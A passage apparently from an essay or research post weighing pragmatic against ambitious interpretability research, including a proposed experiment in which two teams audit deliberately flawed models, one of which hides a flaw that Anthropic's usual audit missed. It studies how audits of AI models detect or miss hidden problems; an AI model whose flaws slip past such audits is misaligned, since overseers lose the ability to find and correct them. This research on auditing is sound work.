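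Supporters of the pragmatic approach can reply that ambitious methods need demanding tests just as much. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition failed under a longer search for damaging removals. A detailed explanation can still be wrong, and practical tasks are one way to find out. Better tests would meet part of the objection, for example by deliberately including misleading clues and checking what a successful method relies on.

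The two sides also set different standards of success. A pragmatic researcher can count an audit as useful if it finds one real problem that other methods missed. Showing that no such problem remains requires either much more complete tools or strong evidence of another kind. In its reports, Anthropic mostly relies on other evidence.

Researchers could measure what interpretability adds by giving two teams the same flawed models and the same amount of time, but letting only one team examine the models' internals. The model with the memory file would be a good candidate because Anthropic's usual audit has already missed its flaw. The set should also include models without flaws, since a team with more tools has more ways to raise a false alarm.
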